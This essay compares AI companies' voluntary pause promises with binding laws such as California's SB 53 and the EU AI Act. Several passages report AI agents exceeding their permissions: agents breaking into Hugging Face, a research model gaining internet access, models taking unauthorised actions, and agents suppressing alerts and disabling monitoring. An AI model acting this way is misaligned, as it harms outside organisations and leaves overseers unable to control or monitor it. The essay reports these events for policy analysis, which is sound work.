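These commitments would not require Anthropic to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a company would be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is strong enough.

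Later versions changed this only slightly. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments don't cover. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to show that the company had broken this promise, because it only has to consider pausing.

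### GovAI's arguments for and against

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because an actual pause would have been a convincing sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk but justifies the release won't get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

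Williams and Freund came to see Anthropic's decision more favourably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Williams and Freund prefer an open admission to either. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the company had not lowered its existing safeguards.

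thezvi agrees that announcing the change was better than breaking the promise silently later. He still thinks that Anthropic should answer for abandoning a commitment on which people had relied. Rawls took a similar view of broken agreements. Openness also doesn't replace the lost protection. If Anthropic one day builds a model it can't make safe while a rival is close behind, the public will know more about the danger but will have no promise that the company will stop.

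### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI, like Anthropic, made its promises depend on rivals. Its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must confirm that such a release has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

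That last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to the weakest competitor's level, but that level still determines how far OpenAI may lower them. If Scree released a dangerous model with almost no safeguards and Tarn had a clause like OpenAI's, Tarn could cut its own safeguards to slightly above Scree's, provided it judged that the total risk had hardly changed.

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. Meta said in its framework from the same month that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk level.

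All four companies have since weakened or voided their promises to pause on their own as danger approached, in some cases by citing competitors, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They used evidence from before 3 June 2026, including public documents and survey answers from five of the companies.

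The grades involve considerable judgement, because reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers share the institute's strong concerns about AI. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards.

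These objections matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy. But a weaker policy doesn't show that any of the four companies released a model that its old promise would have stopped. The finding also singles out companies that had made promises. Four of the other five had not published a full safety framework, so they had much less to weaken. All four of those received lower grades than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

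Dropping the promise seems to have hurt Anthropic little in this ranking. It stayed in first place, with an overall grade of C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. If customers and employees reacted as mildly as the reviewers did, the risk of a damaged reputation deters companies from breaking promises much less than a fine would.

### Pauses that no law required

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held back models or stopped training although no law required them to, which the rivals explanation does not easily account for.

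In April Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The Future of Life Institute describes a system that found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for about two months, until it released Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, before the government's export controls in June.

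The Responsible Scaling Policy was not the reason for that choice. Williams and Freund note that cyberattacks were never a formal risk category in the policy and that version 3.0 removed the references to them. So Anthropic showed its most visible restraint of the spring in an area where it had promised very little.

Training pauses followed in the summer and autumn. The AI Daily Brief reports that in July more than 1,100 people signed a letter that had circulated among staff at frontier developers. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. By early September, both companies had announced pauses.

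| Period in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What prompted this |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Concern about AI agents attacking other systems |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents that it reported in late July |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
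| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and the start of training its next model for about six weeks | According to Amodei, a wish to improve safety in advance |

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of the July incidents. OpenAI described its September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

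Three years earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked every developer to stop large training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, none did, because none could be confident that the others would follow. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped for only weeks, and they had a specific problem to fix: their own models had got out of control. Carrying on exposed them to lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. Three of the four pauses therefore fit the penalties explanation reasonably well, although no authority had ordered them.

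Anthropic's November pause fits it less well. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that no incident prompted the pause and that Amodei spoke of "costly delays". Anthropic moved technical staff to safety work, set up computing systems that better protect model weights, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. The company had gone public only 11 days before the announcement, so its new shareholders would bear part of the cost.

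Amodei had other reasons to want a visible sacrifice. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require similar steps from every developer, and his case is stronger if Anthropic goes first. He also writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. The pause is also too recent to show what Anthropic would do if a rival overtook it.

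### Rivals, cost or conditions from the start

Competition with rivals best explains how companies rewrote their promises. Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all made their safeguards depend on what competitors did. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a wider pause, again with conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that these conditions required well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify, and that no company offered to stop first.

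Cost explains which promises became conditional. Anthropic kept its affordable ASL-3 protections regardless of what its rivals did, but made expensive security and long delays conditional on rivals' actions. If it had worried only about rivals taking advantage of its restraint, it would have attached conditions to the affordable safeguards too.

The effects of cost and competition are hard to separate here. With a six-month lead, Tarn would lose just under a quarter of the extra revenue from a new model if it paused for six weeks, but all of it if it paused until its rival caught up. A company might therefore drop an open-ended promise and still stop work for several weeks, as Anthropic did. This also fits the strain explanation's prediction that a burden is easier to accept if it ends soon. Unfair treatment seems to have played little part, since Anthropic complained that governments were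 slow to regulate, not that they had treated it badly.

These promises were only partly conditional from the start. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed the company to withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think the promise was binding. But the 2023 exception covered only extreme emergencies, and ordinary competition became a sufficient reason a year later. By Rawls's standard, Anthropic should have asked in 2023 whether it could keep the promise with a careless rival close behind. Its later explanation suggests that it either didn't ask or got the answer wrong.

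Anthropic's stated reasons are better evidence of what its managers were thinking than of what caused the change. The 2024 clause shows that they were worried about rivals well before February 2026, so they didn't invent this reason when they rewrote the policy. But they gave several reasons at once, and any of them might have been enough, so rivals may have been partly an excuse. By RAND's assessment, for instance, some safeguards would have been unattainable even if every rival had agreed to wait.

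A change in rivals' behaviour would be a better test. On 29 September 2026, five other companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, joined Anthropic in the White House accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that they agreed to outside audits, internal controls and oversight by their boards. Two months later Anthropic paused its releases. A company that cooperates only when its rivals do might behave this way, but the accord doesn't require anyone to pause, and Amodei's campaign for legislation could explain the decision equally well.

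Anthropic's policy provides another test of whether a company keeps its promises. If Anthropic uses competitors' conduct to justify a high-risk release, its Risk Report must compare the company's safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The board and an independent trust must approve the report. Competitors could then publicly dispute the comparison, although Anthropic may redact parts of it.

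## Whether binding AI laws have held better than promises

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its own policy, but a company can't rewrite a statute. To get around one, it has to break the law, find a reading that permits what it wants to do, or persuade a legislature or court to change it. Laws might therefore hold better than promises, or they might weaken in slower and less visible ways. The record is short, since California's law took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission could not fine frontier developers until that August.

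### A milder law before it began

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recounts how eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower one, SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* compares the two:

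| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year | Not required |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of compute, rising to 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a developer whose model cost $120 million in compute to be fined up to $12 million for a first violation and up to $36 million for a later one.

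Legislators also softened SB 53 before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the weakening followed lobbying by the technology industry.

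OpenAI's part in this is disputed. Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53. In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he alleges that OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies from the law's requirements if they worked with the federal government on evaluating AI. OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin's communications with Californian lawmakers about the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had never opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. He said the subpoena was part of OpenAI's legal dispute with Elon Musk.

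The final law contains a much narrower version of what Calvin describes. The state may let a company follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of California's, but only if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a safety framework. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and normally send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. They may not materially mislead the public about whether they are following their framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for fines.

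The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The new burden was having to follow them. But a company can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose framework included a promise to pause could therefore delete the promise, explain that its rivals had never made one, and still comply. The law would not have stopped AI companies from weakening their pause promises, though it would have made them explain the changes.

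SB 53 may encourage vaguer promises. Tarn risks a fine if it promises to run a particular test and then doesn't, but not if it promises to test "as appropriate". Researchers could test for this effect by comparing how specific the frameworks were before and after January 2026.

### An ambiguous sentence

The first public accusation of violating California's AI safety law came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against such a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

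OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only for a high-risk model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report it published with the model. Calvin replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading also depends on measuring long-range autonomy, which nobody can do reliably. The company admits it has no definitive way to do this, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks without help. Even an outsider who accepts OpenAI's interpretation can't easily check whether the company applied it correctly.

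The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If a court rejects OpenAI's interpretation, the company will have broken the law. Otherwise, the episode shows how a company can comply with its own rule by explaining afterward what the rule meant. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the sentence before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law demands so little.

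Fear of a $1 million fine probably does not explain why OpenAI defended its record. A public finding that it had misled people about safety could cost it far more in lost customers and later lawsuits.

### A break-in that nobody had to report

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways:

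- Someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

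The agents took confidential information but didn't physically hurt anyone. An earlier draft of the law might have covered the break-in, but legislators narrowed some of its reporting categories to require actual harm. OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), which gave the public more information than the law required.

The rule about deceptive models may prove harder to apply. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had to judge for itself whether this counted as deception and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders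 can't request one to see how a company made that judgement.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, in a request quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that circumvent their developer's own security. Neither change would raise the law's maximum fine.

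OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company may have learned from the break-in, since its proposal describes almost exactly what happened at Hugging Face. But Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, suggests the proposal could also create a "moat" around established developers, because start-ups would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He thinks both explanations could be true. OpenAI told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

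The moat argument is weaker under SB 53's present thresholds. The law places no duties on a start-up that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the new duties would fall mainly on OpenAI's largest rivals. The argument would be stronger if California lowered the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic has recommended, and applied the new duties to small developers too.

OpenAI had another commercial reason to want the change. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Unless a law required the same safeguards, its rivals could avoid that burden. If stronger monitoring delays Tarn's next model by two weeks, Tarn loses about $50 million, but it keeps its lead if a law delays its closest rival by the same amount. Such a company could sincerely want safer testing and still be unwilling to adopt it alone, as the rivals explanation predicts.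 If California leaves SB 53 unchanged, it will be easier to tell how much OpenAI's safeguards depend on competitors having to match them.

*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a critical commentary by AI Central, reports that OpenAI went further in September, calling for mandatory national rules and dropping its opposition to four Californian bills. Newsom signed two of them the next day, creating a state framework for independent AI audits. AI Central argues that audits and incident reports favour large companies and don't address the engineering failures that let the agents escape, such as a flawed testing environment. That criticism applies less to OpenAI's August proposal, which was about monitoring and security during testing.

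KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September the legislators behind the state AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification. The legislators said they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but did not see the agreement as a replacement for government action.

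### The state's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. The title of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, both older than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's two claims rest on these laws. The suit therefore does not directly test SB 53, but a breach of another statute could matter to the case because the Unfair Competition Law also covers unlawful business practices.

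The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but removed protections from its experimental models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its internal policies. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. No court has ruled on these claims.

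The older laws give the state remedies that SB 53 lacks. A breach of SB 53's safety duties leads only to a fine, but in this suit the state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's testing and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), says the suit might also help by forcing OpenAI to hand over evidence that gives a fuller account of what happened. Myrow warns that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

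The fines are harder to predict. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents and fined both of the OpenAI entities named, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants. The total was that high, at $1,250 per violation, because there were so many marketing communications. If the court counted OpenAI's public assurances in a similar way, the older law could be far more expensive for the company than SB 53.

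California also had financial reasons not to antagonise OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an estimate that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to budget projections, this money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The suit is therefore some evidence that California is willing to act even against a company it depends on.

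### Whether OpenAI was singled out

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI developer had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is close to a complaint about neutrality in Tyler's sense.

There is some basis for it. The state's suit names only OpenAI, although Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, and Anthropic said its models had got into three outside organisations. However, four days before the state sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accused Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Three other advocacy groups joined that case. Myrow also reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation. The state can answer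 that it based its case on OpenAI's own assurances, the scale of the attack and the company's response to the investigation.

OpenAI's response to California's investigation is the best evidence on whether a sense of unfairness changed the company's conduct. The state announced a formal investigation in September and had served a subpoena by the start of October. It was also monitoring the rest of the industry, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Bonta's office says OpenAI replied with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times.

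If OpenAI did hold back information, it started doing so before the lawsuit it called unfair. It may already have resented the investigation, but companies facing a possible lawsuit have reason to share little anyway, because anything they hand over could be used against them.

Since the suit, OpenAI has complained of unfair treatment, but it has also promised to keep working with the attorney general and listed the safeguards it has added. In Valerie Braithwaite's terms, this looks more like resistance than disengagement. The lawsuit was less than three weeks old in early December, so it is too early to say whether the grievance has made OpenAI less cooperative. If OpenAI answers California's technical questions less fully than those from regulators that haven't sued it, that would be a useful sign that it has.

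### Companies that challenge a law in court

Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers to publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs, according to Sokhansanj. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and violate the company's freedom of speech. The American Bazaar reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

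The rivals explanation predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic would have been less willing to comply once a competitor refused to accept the law. Both published their summaries even though xAI had sued before the law took effect. But publishing a high-level summary is a small burden, and because the law stayed in force, xAI gained no clear advantage by refusing. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI and Anthropic would do if a rival escaped a testing rule that delayed every model by two months.

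xAI also sued in April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, as Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports. Such a lawsuit can weaken a rule without any violation, either by succeeding or by making other states hesitate to pass similar laws.

### Europe's delays

The EU kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. Their providers have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Most breaches carry fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For Tarn, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

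A voluntary code of practice gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright, which fits its later lawsuit over training data. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means. The code may therefore have made compliance easier to observe among companies that were already willing to comply.

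The Commission has started to use its investigatory powers, but outsiders can conclude little from the first four months. Under the Digital Services Act, another EU law, the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening formal proceedings.

The duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, have fared worse. The EU postponed the main group by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. The technical standards companies needed as a guide to compliance were late, which gave the EU a practical reason to wait. Industry had also pressed for a delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission at first ruled out a pause but proposed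 a postponement that November.

The postponement penalises companies that prepared on time. Suppose one company, Tarn, spent $10 million to be ready by August 2026, while another, Scree, spent nothing and lobbied for a delay. Scree saved money for 16 months and Tarn gained nothing by being ready, so Tarn has less reason to prepare for the next deadline.

The high-risk duties affect banks, employers and manufacturers in every EU country, whereas the duties for frontier models mostly affect a few foreign companies. This may help explain why the EU postponed the high-risk duties but not the frontier-model duties, because a rule that burdens many domestic firms has more opponents with influence at home. If so, a compute threshold that falls every year would gain opponents as it reached more companies.

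### Washington's changing rules

Federal rules have changed mainly because governments reversed their policies. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter but had not finalised it. Once the order was revoked, a developer that had been complying could stop reporting without breaking any rule.

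The review that Trump created in June 2026 is voluntary, but the export controls imposed that month on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were binding. Anthropic evidently obeyed them, even though this meant withdrawing products it was already selling. Managers who deliberately violate American export controls can face up to 20 years in prison, while SB 53 doesn't put them at personal risk. The episode fits the explanation that companies comply because of penalties, but Anthropic may also have wanted to avoid a wider conflict with the government, and one case isn't enough to separate these motives.

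SB 53 also depends on the federal government, because federal law can override it. California's Department of Justice counts three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI. One failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In its lobbying, OpenAI has neither consistently opposed nor consistently supported regulation. It asked the federal government for relief from state AI bills in March 2025, but by August 2026, according to Engadget, it was presenting state laws as a possible foundation for a national standard.

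### Law and voluntary promises compared

The texts of binding AI laws have held up better than companies' promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their own promises to pause, while SB 53 survived its first year and attracted proposals to make it stricter. A company that wants to weaken a law needs the agreement of people outside the company. Lobbying takes time, often happens in public and may fail, as it did when the EU went ahead with its rules for general-purpose models.

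But this comparison is biased in favor of the laws, because they demanded less. The companies had promised to stop work, which could put them behind their competitors, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to publish and follow a plan of their own choosing. SB 1047, a California bill with heavier obligations and larger fines, never became law. If it had, developers might have complied, or they might have fought it in court and persuaded Congress to override it. We can't tell which from the survival of a milder law.

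Pressure has weakened the laws mostly through changes to definitions and deadlines, and through lawsuits. If the accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex is correct, a company may also have broken SB 53 outright, but this is hard to establish because the law's wording is disputed. Legislators made the largest concessions while SB 53 was still a bill, so a study that begins when a law takes effect would miss much of the weakening.

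Still, even a narrow law changes what happens after a company breaks its word. Critics could complain when Anthropic withdrew its pause promise, but they had no legal recourse. If a developer breaks a promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the attorney general can sue. The law's whistleblower protections should also help expose breaches that outsiders can't see.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. By that standard, the law could succeed without making companies much safer at first. That depends on the state receiving enough information about serious incidents, but the largest known incident of 2026 fell outside the reporting rule.

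### What data would test the comparison

California must publish its first annual incident report by early 2027, and a separate report on employee disclosures. The state's technology department must also recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the reports will combine cases and leave out company names, so researchers won't be able to see whether a company complied less after a rival overtook it or after the state sued it.

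There are also very few cases. Suppose eight developers each release four models a year, and all 32 releases in the first year comply with SB 53. The true violation rate could still be as high as about 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After three years without a violation, that upper limit would fall to about 3%, if the companies and the rule stayed the same.

A better record would list every duty, when it was due, when each company met it and roughly what it cost. It would start when a legislature or company first proposed the rule, and note each later change and who had asked for it. It would track voluntary promises the same way, counting a sentence deleted from a safety framework as a change, like an amendment to a statute. Researchers could then compare laws and promises that cost about the same, rather than a promise to stop training with a legal duty to publish a document.

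New York's law, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, will offer an earlier chance to test whether a legal deadline speeds up reporting when it takes effect in January 2027. If companies meet the shorter deadline in New York but still take two weeks to report similar incidents in California, the law is probably causing the faster reports. If they report just as quickly in both states, they may find it easier to follow one procedure everywhere, or they may have been willing to report quickly all along. Their reporting times in California before January 2027 would help show which explanation is right, but only if the state shares them with researchers.
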